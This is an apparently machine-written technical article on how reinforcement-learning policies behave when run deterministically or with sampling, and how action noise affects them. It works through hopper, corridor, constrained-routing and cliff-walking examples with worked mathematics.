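# Deterministic and Sampled Execution of Learned Policies, and Their Sensitivity to Action Noise

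## Policies, sampling and action noise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent learns a policy, a rule for picking an action in each situation. Many standard algorithms learn a stochastic policy, which assigns each situation a probability distribution over the possible actions. During training, the agent draws its actions at random from that distribution. After training, engineers commonly have the agent take one fixed action in each situation instead, usually the most probable action or the average one.

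That change replaces the policy that generated the training data with a different one. On a physical machine, a motor may also deliver more or less torque than the controller commands, and outside forces push on the machine. Sampling and hardware error both alter the action that reaches the system, and either can matter for safety when one wrong action leads to an irreversible outcome, such as a fall.

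### A hopper that must not fall

The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page describes a simulated two-dimensional robot with a torso, thigh, lower leg and single foot, connected by three hinges. Its task is to hop forward. Every 0.008 seconds, the agent reads eleven numbers (the torso's height, four angles and six velocities) and outputs three torques, one per hinge, each between −1 and 1.

Researchers model a task like this as a Markov decision process. Its states are the hopper's postures and velocities, and its actions are the torques. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function scores each step. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action.

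On each step, the hopper earns 1 point for staying upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a thousandth of the sum of its squared torques. Its torso starts about 1.25 metres up. The episode ends if the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) either way. These fallen states are the failure set, which the system must never enter. An episode without a fall ends after 1,000 steps, or 8 simulated seconds.

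The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With no discounting (γ = 1), a hopper moving steadily at 2 metres per second collects roughly 3 points a step, which adds up to about 3,000 over a full episode, or about 600 if it falls after 200 steps. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps (0.8 seconds) ahead counts for only 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

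The reward contains no explicit penalty for falling, but a hopper that falls loses whatever it would have earned afterwards. The learning algorithm therefore has to take into account why an episode stopped. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), the paper on the software library that hosts the hopper, distinguishes termination, which depends on the state reached, from truncation, which is only a time limit. The algorithm sets the value of the future to zero after a fall, but if the episode reaches the limit of 1,000 steps, it uses an estimate of what the hopper would have gone on to earn.

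### From a distribution to a single action

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of action a in state s. The two common forms are a categorical distribution, used when the actions form a short list, and a Gaussian (bell curve), used when they are continuous. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) notes that implementations of proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm, normally make these choices.

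In the categorical case, a neural network outputs one score per action. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if a controller for one hinge can apply a torque of −1, 0 or +1, and the network's scores are 1.61, 0 and 1.39, then the exponentials are about 5, 1 and 4, and the probabilities are about 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4.

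- The mode, or most probable action, is −1.
- The mean is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = −0.1, a torque that the controller cannot apply. The nearest one it can apply, 0, is the least probable of the three.
- To sample, the computer draws a number evenly between 0 and 1. Below 0.5 it applies −1, from 0.5 to 0.6 it applies 0, and above that +1.

Actions such as "open the door" and "ring the bell" cannot be averaged, so deterministic execution of a categorical policy nearly always uses the mode rather than the mean.

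The number of discrete actions grows quickly with the number of joints: with three settings per joint, the hopper has 27 and a seven-joint arm has 2,187 (Lillicrap, Hunt et al., 2015, *Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*). For continuous torques, the network instead outputs the mean μ of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A sample is μ + σz, where z is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.3, a draw of z = 1 gives a torque of 0.5, and about two thirds of samples fall between −0.1 and 0.5. A Gaussian's density peaks at its mean (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*), so the mode is also 0.2. In the usual diagonal form, each hinge gets its own independent draw, so the hopper needs three draws 125 times a second.

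A Gaussian's mean and mode coincide, but its samples are unbounded and a motor's torque is limited. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) therefore passes each sample through tanh, which maps it into the interval from −1 to 1 and shifts the mode and the mean by different amounts. For a Gaussian with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the density after tanh peaks at about 0.69, while the average action is about 0.39. Code usually takes tanh of the Gaussian's mean instead, which gives 0.46. The "deterministic action" of such a policy is therefore ambiguous unless someone states how they computed it, and the discrepancy grows with σ.

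### Entropy regularization and three algorithms

How much spread a policy keeps depends on its training. Left to maximize return alone, an algorithm has little reason to preserve randomness once it has found good actions. Entropy regularization supplies one. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

H(π(· | s)) = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s), summed over the actions a.

It is 0 when one action has all the probability and ln 3, about 1.1, when three actions share it equally. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, write the regularized objective for a finite set of states and actions as expected return plus weighted, discounted entropy:

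maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] + α E[Σ γᵗ H(π(· | sₜ))], summed over time steps t.

The weight α is the temperature. Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary objective, and a higher α gives more random policies. Only the ratio of reward to temperature matters, so scaling the reward has the same effect as changing α. Haarnoja and colleagues multiplied the hopper's reward by 5, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.2.

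The best policy under this objective has a closed form, again a softmax:

π(a | s) = exp(q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(q(s, b)/α), with the sum over all actions b.

Here q(s, a) is the soft action value, which is the immediate reward for action a plus the largest discounted sum of rewards and weighted entropy that the agent can collect afterwards. If two actions have values of 1.0 and 0.5, the policy chooses the better one with a probability of 62 percent at α = 1 and more than 99 percent at α = 0.1.

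The softmax never reorders the actions, so the mode is always the action with the highest q. Taking the mode does not remove the effect of entropy regularization, because q already includes the entropy that the agent expects to collect later. A state with many acceptable actions therefore has a higher value than it would from reward alone, and the mode still favors actions that lead to such states. For this reason, Haarnoja and colleagues warn that the mean action of their trained policy need not be the action that maximizes return.

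Three algorithms account for much of the experimental work on this subject, and their policies differ in kind:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, trains a stochastic policy by raising the probability of actions that did better than expected, and removes the incentive to move that probability far in a single update.
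- Soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm of Haarnoja and colleagues, fits a tanh-squeezed Gaussian as closely as it can to the softmax solution above.
- Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), from Lillicrap and colleagues, trains a network that outputs one action per state, and adjusts it towards the actions that a second network, the critic, rates highest.

PPO can also include an entropy bonus, but Schulman and colleagues left it out in their tests on simulated robots. A PPO policy may therefore be spread out because of how it was initialized and when training stopped, not because it was rewarded for randomness.

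### Three sources of randomness

Random variation can enter an action in three ways, and papers sometimes call all of them "action noise".

Exploration noise is used during training because an agent that always repeats its current best guess never finds out about alternatives. A deterministic policy like DDPG's needs noise from outside. The *Technical Report on Reinforcement Learning Control on the Lucas-Nülle Inverted Pendulum* (2024) adds noise to the policy's output during training and uses the policy alone during application. The noise follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which each value keeps part of the previous one. It therefore pushes in one direction for several steps in a row, long enough to move a heavy mechanism that would barely respond to independent noise at each step. PPO and SAC don't need added noise because they explore by sampling actions from their own distributions.

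A system that samples at deployment keeps drawing actions from its policy after training. This is a design choice that one line of code can reverse. Most benchmark results come from systems run without sampling. Lillicrap and colleagues tested DDPG without exploration noise. Haarnoja and colleagues turned the noise off for DDPG and PPO and used the mean action for SAC, but they left the noise on for one competing method, soft Q-learning, so a single chart can mix deterministic and sampled execution.

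Execution noise is any difference between the action a policy outputs and the action that reaches the system. Gearbox friction can cause it, as can a gust of wind that acts like an extra torque. Unlike exploration noise, it cannot be turned off in the policy, and it is not recorded in the training data. DDPG stores each action with its exploration noise included, so the outcome is paired with the torque that was sent. If the policy sends 0.2 and a faulty motor delivers 0.6, however, the log still holds 0.2, and the algorithm treats the error as randomness in the environment.

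Simulators have no execution noise unless someone adds it. MuJoCo, the physics engine that simulates the hopper, "produces deterministic results", according to DeepMind's *Opening up a physics simulator for robotics*. The standard hopper varies only in its starting position and velocities, each by up to 0.005. A deterministic policy repeats an episode exactly if it starts from the same state.

### Four test conditions

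A trained policy can be tested under four conditions: with or without sampling, and with or without execution noise. The table shows these conditions for one hinge in a state where the policy's mean torque is 0.2, assuming a policy standard deviation of 0.3 and an actuator error with a standard deviation of 0.4.

| Execution | Execution noise | Torque that reaches the hinge | Standard deviation | Typical setting |
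|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | No | 0.2 | 0 | Benchmark evaluation |
| Sampled | No | 0.2 + policy draw | 0.3 | PPO or SAC training in a simulator |
| Deterministic | Yes | 0.2 + actuator error | 0.4 | Robot with sampling turned off |
| Sampled | Yes | 0.2 + policy draw + actuator error | 0.5 | Robot with sampling left on |

The standard deviation in the last row is 0.5 rather than 0.7 because the variances of independent random quantities add, and variance is the square of the standard deviation. In general, the variance of a sum is the two variances plus twice their covariance, which measures how far the two quantities move together. Independence makes the covariance zero, so the variance here is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, and its square root is 0.5. The sum of two independent Gaussians is also Gaussian, so the torque in the last row still follows a bell curve around 0.2, with a wider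 spread.

The larger source of noise therefore contributes most of the total variance. Turning sampling off on this robot lowers the total standard deviation by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4. With a better motor, whose error had a standard deviation of 0.1, it would lower the total by about two thirds, from about 0.32 to 0.1. A comparison of sampled and deterministic execution in a noiseless simulator therefore overstates how much turning sampling off changes the spread of torques on a robot with imprecise motors. The change in spread does not determine the change in return, because the most probable action and a sampled one can lead to different outcomes even when the spread is small.

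This arithmetic may not hold if the motor's error grows with the torque requested, because the two noises are then no longer independent. Bounds on the action also matter. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) adds exploration noise and then clips the result to the permitted range, and any noise test on a bounded motor has to do something similar. With a mean torque of 0.9 and a total deviation of 0.5, about 42 percent of draws exceed a limit of 1. Clipping them narrows the spread and pulls the average below 0.9.

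Action noise of the same average size can have different effects depending on its source. SAC's network sets the spread of its actions separately for each state, so training can narrow it where precision matters, such as when a hopper lands. Actuator noise isn't adjusted this way. It is therefore easier for a hopper to stay up under its own sampling than under motor error of the same average size, so the results of noise tests depend heavily on the protocol.

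### MuJoCo and its tasks

Most of the evidence from simulation comes from MuJoCo ("Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact"), a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move under forces and contact. Todorov, Erez and Tassa presented it in *MuJoCo* (2012) as a tool for model-based control. According to DeepMind's *Overview* in the software's documentation, Roboti LLC first developed it. DeepMind then bought it, made it free in October 2021 and opened the source code in May 2022.

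Contact is the difficult part of simulating a hopper, because the hopper's motion depends heavily on the instants when its foot meets the ground. Older robotics engines either left contact out or treated it as a stiff spring, which requires very small time steps. MuJoCo finds the contact forces by solving a convex optimization problem, which can be done efficiently. It often runs much faster than real time, which helps when an algorithm needs a million steps of practice.

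The tasks spread along with the algorithms. Lillicrap and colleagues ran DDPG on more than twenty physics tasks, nearly all of them in MuJoCo. OpenAI Gym, a library that gave many tasks a common programming interface, included a set of MuJoCo robots. Schulman and colleagues used seven of these to tune PPO, which gave anyone with a new algorithm a reason to report results on the same tasks. Gymnasium, Gym's maintained successor, has eleven MuJoCo tasks, and Towers and colleagues attribute their popularity as benchmarks to high dimensionality, non-linear dynamics and the need for precise control. The tasks also suit noise tests because torques are continuous, so a tester can add an error of any size and repeat the run exactly.

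*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) presents a second family of MuJoCo tasks with a common structure and easily interpreted rewards. Its version of the hopper has an additional joint. When this hopper falls, it earns no reward, but the episode continues to step 1,000.

Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, ran the same algorithms on the Gym and DeepMind hoppers. SAC solved the Gym version but struggled on DeepMind's. Two model-based methods, which practise in a simulator they learn, matched or beat SAC on the Gym hopper but earned no reward on DeepMind's. Gym's rule that ends an episode at a fall does not explain most of the gap, because SAC and one of the model-based methods did about as well on the Gym hopper without it. Reports of noise results on "the hopper" therefore need to name the suite, especially when they concern falling, which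 ends the episode in Gym but only forfeits reward in DeepMind's suite.

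## Counterexamples in which the most probable action and sampling give different results

Every finite Markov decision process with discounted rewards has at least one optimal policy that takes a single fixed action in each state. An agent can therefore search only deterministic policies, as Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan point out in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994). This is because the value of a stochastic policy in a state is the average of its actions' values, weighted by their probabilities, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. Replacing the random choice with the highest-valued action in every state therefore never lowers the return.

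However, the most probable action may not be the highest-valued one. The two are guaranteed to agree only if the policy is already optimal, because an optimal policy gives no probability to inferior actions. Suppose a robot must cross a corridor of ten squares and always observes its exact position. Its training stopped early, and on every square it steps forward with probability 0.4 and stands still with probability 0.6. Under sampling, it needs an average of 2.5 moves per square, or 25 in all. Deterministic execution always picks standing still, so the robot never leaves the first square. The theorem guarantees an optimal deterministic policy, which crosses in ten moves, but that policy isn't the mode of the one the robot learned.

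The configuration file of RLlib, an open-source reinforcement-learning library, includes a warning that policy-gradient algorithms can find an optimal stochastic policy, and that evaluation with exploration switched off will not use it. In the forum thread *Deploying a learned policy under "explore=False / True"*, this confused a user, klausk55, who had assumed the deterministic action was the optimal one. Another user, arturn, replied that RLlib leaves sampling on by default for policy-gradient methods and off for Q-learning, which learns action values and takes the action with the highest value. He added that if the learned distribution is extremely narrow, deterministic and sampled execution should be almost the same. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it can fail badly when the agent cannot observe the whole state.

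### Hidden state

A textbook example, the short corridor, has three squares in a row and an exit at the right-hand end. The agent starts on the leftmost square and receives a reward of −1 for each step. It can go right or left, but the two actions are swapped on the middle square, so "right" moves it left. Going left on the first square leaves it where it is. All three squares look identical to the agent, so a policy without memory is fully described by the probability p of choosing "right".

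Writing v₁, v₂ and v₃ for the expected return from each square gives three equations:

v₁ = −1 + p v₂ + (1 − p) v₁

v₂ = −1 + p v₁ + (1 − p) v₃

v₃ = −1 + (1 − p) v₂

Their solution for the starting square is

v₁ = −(4 − 2p) / (p(1 − p)).

The return is highest, at about −11.7, when p² − 4p + 2 = 0, which gives p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The most probable action under that policy is "right", but an agent that always goes right moves back and forth between the first and middle squares forever. Always going left is no better, since the agent never leaves the first square.

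| Probability of "right" | Average steps to the exit |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 0.59 | 11.7 |
| 0.9 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 204 |
| 1 | never arrives |

The policy with p = 0.99 is nearly deterministic, so by arturn's rule, always taking its most probable action should give almost the same behavior as sampling. But the agent gets out only because of the remaining 1 percent of randomness. The table also gives evidence against the seemingly cautious compromise of sampling from a sharpened distribution, since raising the probability of the likelier action from 0.59 to 0.9 doubles the length of the journey.

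Singh and colleagues use an even smaller example to show that the loss has no upper limit. The agent moves between two states that it cannot tell apart. In each state, one action takes it to the other state and gives a reward of R, while the other action leaves it in place and gives −R. The two actions swap roles between the states. At best, a deterministic policy receives R once and then −R on every later step, for a return of R − γR/(1 − γ). A policy that chooses each action with probability 1/2 has an expected return of 0. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the returns are −8 and 0, and the gap between them grows in proportion to R.

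In both examples, sampling is a simple substitute for memory. The coin flip is still far from optimal. An agent that alternated between the two actions would lose R at most once and then earn R forever, for a return of at least 8, and an agent that saw the state would get 10. In the corridor, three steps (right, left, right) reach the exit, so an agent that could count its steps would need no randomness.

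How well a stochastic memoryless policy substitutes for memory depends on how much computation the alternatives need. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, say that methods that estimate the hidden state from past observations are notorious for requiring a lot of it. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Littman's proof that finding the optimal memoryless policy is also NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Singh and colleagues also found that the best memoryless policy may depend on where the agent starts. In one of their examples, any change to the policy that raises the value of one observation lowers that of another, which never happens in a fully observed process.

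It is easy to create hidden state of this sort by accident, for example by leaving velocities out of the controller's inputs. The simulated hopper's eleven inputs include its velocities. Without them, a given posture would look the same to the controller whether the hopper was rising or falling, so the controller would have to apply the same torque, or the same distribution of torques, in both cases.

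### Uncertainty about an environment the agent has not seen

An agent with perfect sensors can face the same problem if its training was limited. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that trains in some environments and then has to act in new ones. Many different environments may be consistent with its training data, and the paper models each test episode as a random draw from them. The agent cannot observe which environment was drawn, just as the agent in the corridor cannot observe its position. If the draw uses the right probabilities, a policy's average return in this model equals its expected return at test time.

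Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which an agent guesses what a picture of clothing shows. A right guess ends the episode, while a wrong one gives a reward of -1 and the agent sees the same picture again. They trained a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network) on 10,000 images. On a new image, this agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer at every step. Two variants did as well on the training images and better on new ones. One guessed at random after a wrong first guess, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely.

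Working down the list is the best strategy, but it needs memory. Without memory, the best policy guesses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the agent's belief in it. Suppose the agent believes a picture has a 90 percent chance of showing a sneaker and a 10 percent chance of showing an ankle boot. The square roots are in the ratio 3 to 1, so it should guess "sneaker" 75 percent of the time.

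- Guessing 75 to 25 leads to 0.6 wrong guesses on average.
- Guessing 90 to 10, in line with its beliefs, leads to 1.
- Always guessing "sneaker" leads to none in nine cases out of ten and to an endless series in the tenth.
- Trying the sneaker and then the boot leads to 0.1.

Sampling from a well-calibrated distribution is much safer here than taking its mode, but it is still not random enough. Taking the mode would be right if the agent had only one guess, but it does badly over repeated guesses because the agent can keep making the same mistake.

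More randomness does not generally help in unfamiliar surroundings. Ghosh and colleagues construct a maze shaped like a binary tree, with a fork at each level. The exit is at either the far left or the far right of the bottom row, with equal probability, and an agent that reaches any other place at the bottom starts again from the top. The best memoryless policy flips a coin at the first fork and then always keeps going the same way, so half of its descents succeed. A deterministic policy can find the exit in only one of the two possible mazes. A policy with even a 10 percent chance of a wrong turn at every later fork succeeds in at most 7 percent of descents when the maze has 20 levels. The agent needs randomness only at the first fork, so neither always sampling nor always taking the most probable action works well for an ordinary entropy-regularized policy.

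Another construction from the same work concerns rare harms. An action gives a reward of 1 per step in 99 percent of the possible environments and, say, −199 in the rest. Always taking it is optimal in 99 percent of environments, but its average reward is −1 per step. Choosing between this action and doing nothing with equal probability halves the average loss, because the agent takes the dangerous action half as often. Randomizing therefore improves on the overconfident policy, but the deterministic policy of always doing nothing is better still.

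There was also some evidence of this overconfidence in trained agents. When Ghosh and colleagues trained PPO on only 50 levels of a maze game, its return on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from. This result compares PPO at two stages of training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of switching between sampling and the most probable action.

### Two good actions with a bad one between them

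Choosing the mean instead of the mode can matter as much as turning off sampling. For example, a car is heading straight for a post. Steering runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and anything between −0.3 and 0.3 hits the post. The policy puts 55 percent of its probability in a narrow peak around −0.6 and 45 percent in an equally narrow peak around 0.6. Its mode is −0.6, which steers the car past the post on the left. Its mean is 0.55 × (−0.6) + 0.45 × 0.6 = −0.06, an action the policy would almost never sample, and it steers the car into the post.

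Sampling once and holding that steering until the car has passed works as well as taking the mode, but drawing a new sample at every control step does not. If the controller redraws its steering 25 times on the approach with the same probabilities, the lefts and rights largely cancel, and the average steering falls inside the dangerous range about 97 percent of the time. This figure is a worst case, because in practice the policy would probably start to favour the left once the car had drifted left. Still, sampling at a high rate can reproduce the behaviour of the mean. Holding each sample for longer avoids this cancellation, for the same reason that correlated exploration noise can move a heavy mechanism.

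With continuous actions, the mode can also be misleading, because it marks the highest peak in probability density, which may not hold the most probability. Suppose the left peak holds 30 percent of the probability with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the right peak holds 70 percent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The left peak is about twice as high, so the mode is on the left even though most samples go right. If the two peaks are nearly equal in height, a small change in the car's position can change which one is higher, and a controller that recomputes the mode at every step may then switch sides halfway.

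The usual Gaussian policy cannot represent two peaks. Fitting one by maximum likelihood to drivers who passed the post equally often on each side, at −0.6 and 0.6, gives a mean and mode of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Deterministic execution then always hits the post, while one held sample hits it about 38 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning would normally penalize the collisions and push the Gaussian to one side, so this failure is more likely in a policy copied from human examples.

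### The mode of a squashed Gaussian

The usual deterministic action of SAC, tanh of the Gaussian's mean, is generally not the mode of its policy, and a short derivation shows where the mode lies. Let m and s be the Gaussian's mean and standard deviation in one action dimension, u a draw from it, and a = tanh(u) the action. Because tanh compresses large values of u into a narrow strip near 1 or −1, probability piles up there. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) gives the change-of-variables formula for the resulting log-density, which in one dimension is

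ln π(a | s) = −(u − m)²/(2s²) − ln(1 − tanh²(u)) + constant.

(The s on the left is the state; everywhere else in this derivation it is the standard deviation.) The derivative of the first term with respect to u is −(u − m)/s², and that of the second is 2 tanh(u). Since a always increases with u, the density peaks at the same place whichever of the two one varies. Setting the sum of the derivatives to zero gives the condition for the mode:

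u = m + 2s² tanh(u).

For m = s = 0.5, starting from u = 0.5 and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side gives 0.73, 0.81 and 0.84, converging to about 0.844. The mode is tanh(0.844) = 0.69, as in the earlier example. With the same m but s = 0.1, the mode is about 0.47, nearly equal to tanh(m) = 0.46. With s = 1, it is 0.99, close to full torque.

At m = 0 the equation always has the solution u = 0. When 2s² > 1, or s is above about 0.71, two more solutions appear, one on either side of 0, and the density has two peaks. For s = 1 the peaks are at a = −0.96 and 0.96, where the density is nearly twice as high as at a = 0. The standard deterministic action, tanh(0) = 0, is then at the local minimum between them.

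According to *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), the popular library Stable-Baselines3 defines the "mode" of a squashed Gaussian as tanh of the mean. That action is actually the median, because half of the Gaussian's draws lie on each side of its mean and tanh preserves their order.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rethinking Soft Actor-Critic in High-Dimensional Action Spaces* that the error reduces performance. They compared standard SAC with a corrected version on four tasks from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot with two hands. The tasks were lifting a barbell, turning cubes in the hands, and two versions of rearranging a bookshelf. The robot has 61 action dimensions, so small shifts in each could add up. The corrected version computes the density at about 5,000 points in each action dimension and picks the point where it is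 highest. With five random seeds, it earned more reward than standard SAC on all four tasks.

The result is suggestive but hard to attribute to the mode alone. Chen and colleagues describe the correction as a change at inference, yet they also report faster learning. Choosing a different action at evaluation can raise the scores on a learning curve but cannot improve what the network has learned. Evaluating the same saved networks with both actions would separate the two effects.

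There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the true mode is always better. If SAC matched its softmax target perfectly, the mode would be the action with the highest soft value, but SAC is limited to squashed Gaussians, and a wide one has peaks near the action limits regardless of the soft values. With m = 0 and s = 1, the correction would give almost full torque in one direction or the other, even if the critic's value was highest at a torque of 0. The median avoids this artefact, but it is not guaranteed to be a good action either.

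*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* reports a case in which the shape of the squashed density hurt performance more than the choice of test action did. The experiment used an existing SAC policy as a prior, which the new policy was rewarded for resembling, and froze the new policy for a million steps while the critic learned. Performance still collapsed once the policy began training. Performance stayed close to the original policy's when the prior's density was replaced with an ordinary Gaussian centred on tanh(m), with a standard deviation of 0.05. A plausible explanation is that the original density rewarded actions nearer the limits than those the prior policy took when run deterministically. But the replacement was also much narrower, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of centre and width.

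Removing tanh to avoid this problem can hurt performance. *Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that SAC performed drastically worse without it, even with a penalty to discourage excessive actions, possibly because the entropy bonus keeps increasing as an unbounded Gaussian widens. Two other algorithms gained little from tanh or did worse with it, so the dependence seems specific to SAC.

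### Values that count future randomness

Because soft action values include later entropy, the mode of an entropy-regularized policy can be an action that earns less reward. For deterministic dynamics, the equation for the soft action value in Massiani and colleagues is

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γα ln Σ exp(q(s′, b)/α),

where s′ is the next state, s is again the current state, and the sum runs over the actions b available in s′. If s′ offers n actions, the logarithmic term, including its factor α, lies between the largest q there and that value plus α ln n. It reaches the upper end when all n are equally good. That extra credit assumes that the agent will go on sampling.

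In this example, an agent chooses between two doors, with a temperature of 0.2 and no discounting. Choosing a door gives no reward. The narrow door leads to a single action with a reward of 1.0, and the wide door leads to four actions with a reward of 0.8 each.

- The narrow door's soft value is 1.0.
- The wide door's is 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 4, or about 1.08.
- The softmax policy therefore takes the wide door with a probability of about 0.6, and its mode is the wide door.

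Deterministic execution earns 0.8 every time. Sampling earns an average of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.0, or about 0.88, because it sometimes takes the narrow door. Always taking the narrow door would earn 1.0. Removing the randomness lowers the return, even though the agent observes the full state and training has found the exact optimum of its objective.

The most probable action changes when α ln 4 equals the 0.2 difference in reward, at a temperature α of about 0.14. At a temperature of 0.1, the narrow door has the higher soft value, so deterministic execution earns the full 1.0 while sampling earns about 0.93. The same task can therefore favor either form of execution, depending on the temperature used in training. The effect can be much larger over a long episode. With γ = 0.99 and a temperature of 0.2, having four equally good actions at every future step adds about 27 points of soft value,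 none of which appears in the return.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the same tendency with a grid world where an agent must reach a target without crossing a fenced edge. As they raised the temperature, the most probable route moved away from the fence and became longer. An agent that always takes the most probable action, without execution noise, gains nothing from the extra options along that route and arrives later. With execution noise, the detour may be worthwhile because more of the actions that noise could substitute for the intended one are harmless.

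### Limits on average cost

So far the agent has had a single quantity to maximize. Designers sometimes add a second quantity that must not exceed a limit, such as the probability of a collision. An optimal policy may then have to randomize, even if it sees the full state and the objective has no entropy bonus.

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The fast one earns a reward of 10 but leads to a collision on 10 percent of trips, while the slow one earns 6 and never leads to one. The operator allows an average collision rate of 6 percent. The best policy within that limit takes the fast route on 60 percent of trips, which reaches the limit exactly and earns 8.4 on average. The fast route is the policy's most probable action, so deterministic execution takes it on every trip. This raises both the average reward to 10 and the collision rate to 10 percent, which breaks the limit. An evaluation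 that measured only reward would show an improvement and miss the violation.

With a collision limit of 4 percent, the best policy takes the fast route on 40 percent of trips and earns 7.6 on average. Its most probable action is now the slow route, which earns 6 and causes no collisions. Always taking the most probable action therefore replaces the mixture with a single route, and a small change in the limit determines whether the operator earns less or has more collisions.

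Usually only a small part of the policy needs to be random. For a finite process with discounted rewards and costs, one can write the problem as a linear program whose unknowns are the discounted frequencies with which the agent takes each action in each state. The program has one equation per state and one inequality for the cost limit. An optimal corner has no more nonzero unknowns than constraints. Each state the agent visits has at least one nonzero unknown, so if the agent visits every state, the policy chooses randomly in at most one state, between two actions. An engineer could randomize only in that state, whereas sampling from a broad learned policy randomizes everywhere.

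A limit on the average collision rate still allows a 10 percent risk of collision on each trip that takes the fast route. If the operator instead requires that the robot never collide, the optimal policy always takes the slow route. Sampling can then become worse than executing the mode, because a softmax policy gives every available action some probability. If the policy takes the fast route on 5 percent of trips, sampling causes a collision about once in 200 trips, while the mode causes none.

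## Formal models of noise and interference in execution

Execution noise can make an agent take a harmful action to which its policy assigns zero probability. A policy can allow for this by keeping to states where a wrong action does little damage. Formal models of the problem differ mainly in the assumed source of the wrong action.

### A walk along a cliff

The standard textbook example is a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and must reach the bottom-right one, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. In Packt's *Cliff walking example of on-policy and off-policy of TD control*, each move gives a reward of −1, while stepping onto the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted.

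Without noise, the best route is the shortest one, which runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves. A route one row farther from the cliff takes 15, and the route along the top row takes 17.

If the agent moves in a random direction 10 percent of the time, and a quarter of those moves go down, each move has a 2.5 percent chance of a downward slip. On the edge route, the agent makes ten moves from squares directly above the cliff, so its chance of falling is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 percent. A fall loses the agent 100 points and returns it to the start, while the far route is only four moves longer. The averages below count only downward slips, since random moves in other directions affect the three routes about equally. They assume that an agent on an upper row climbs back after a slip.

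| Route | Return without slips | Average return with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −13 | −43.7 |
| Middle row | −15 | −16.3 |
| Far route | −17 | −17.7 |

As noise increases, the edge goes from the best route to the worst by a wide margin. The middle row matches the edge at only about one slip in 500 moves, because an agent there falls only if it slips twice in succession.

### What SARSA and Q-learning learn

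Like Q-learning, the SARSA algorithm estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. In this example, both usually take the action with the highest estimate and otherwise move at random to explore, a scheme known as ε-greedy. They differ in one term of the update they make after a move from s to s′ with reward r:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)], with the maximum over all actions b

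SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here η is a step size, and a′ is the action the agent takes next, which may be random. Q-learning values each square as if the agent will make no more random moves, so an edge square ten moves from the goal is worth −10. SARSA's estimate also includes the occasional slip, which loses the agent 100 points and adds another journey of about 17 moves. The risk of a slip on a single move lowers the square's value by about 2.7 points, and these losses add up along the edge. The tutorial *TD Learning* explains SARSA's detour this way.

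SARSA typically ends up on the far route. *Temporal Difference Learning*, another tutorial, gives the length of this route as about 17 steps, compared with 13 for Q-learning's. By the averages above, the middle row would be slightly better than the far route. SARSA learns from single moves, so a recent fall can weigh heavily on its estimates, which probably explains why it ends up on the far route instead.

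Which policy is better depends on the conditions of execution. Q-learning's route is four points better if the designer turns exploration off after training and nothing else disturbs the agent, but SARSA's is about 26 points better if the noise persists.

What the agent learns from a fall also depends on the source of the noise. When the agent explores by moving down, the fall lowers the estimated value of "down". If wind pushed the agent down while it was trying to go right, the fall would lower the estimated value of "right", because the log records only the intended action. Q-learning too would then learn to stay away from the edge, since the wind is part of the environment.

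### Treating the noise as part of the environment

*Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2018) defines an exploration-conscious criterion, which asks for the policy π that earns the highest return when each action comes from π with probability 1 − α and from a fixed noise policy π₀ with probability α. (This α is not the temperature of entropy regularization.) With ε-greedy exploration, π₀ chooses uniformly among all actions.

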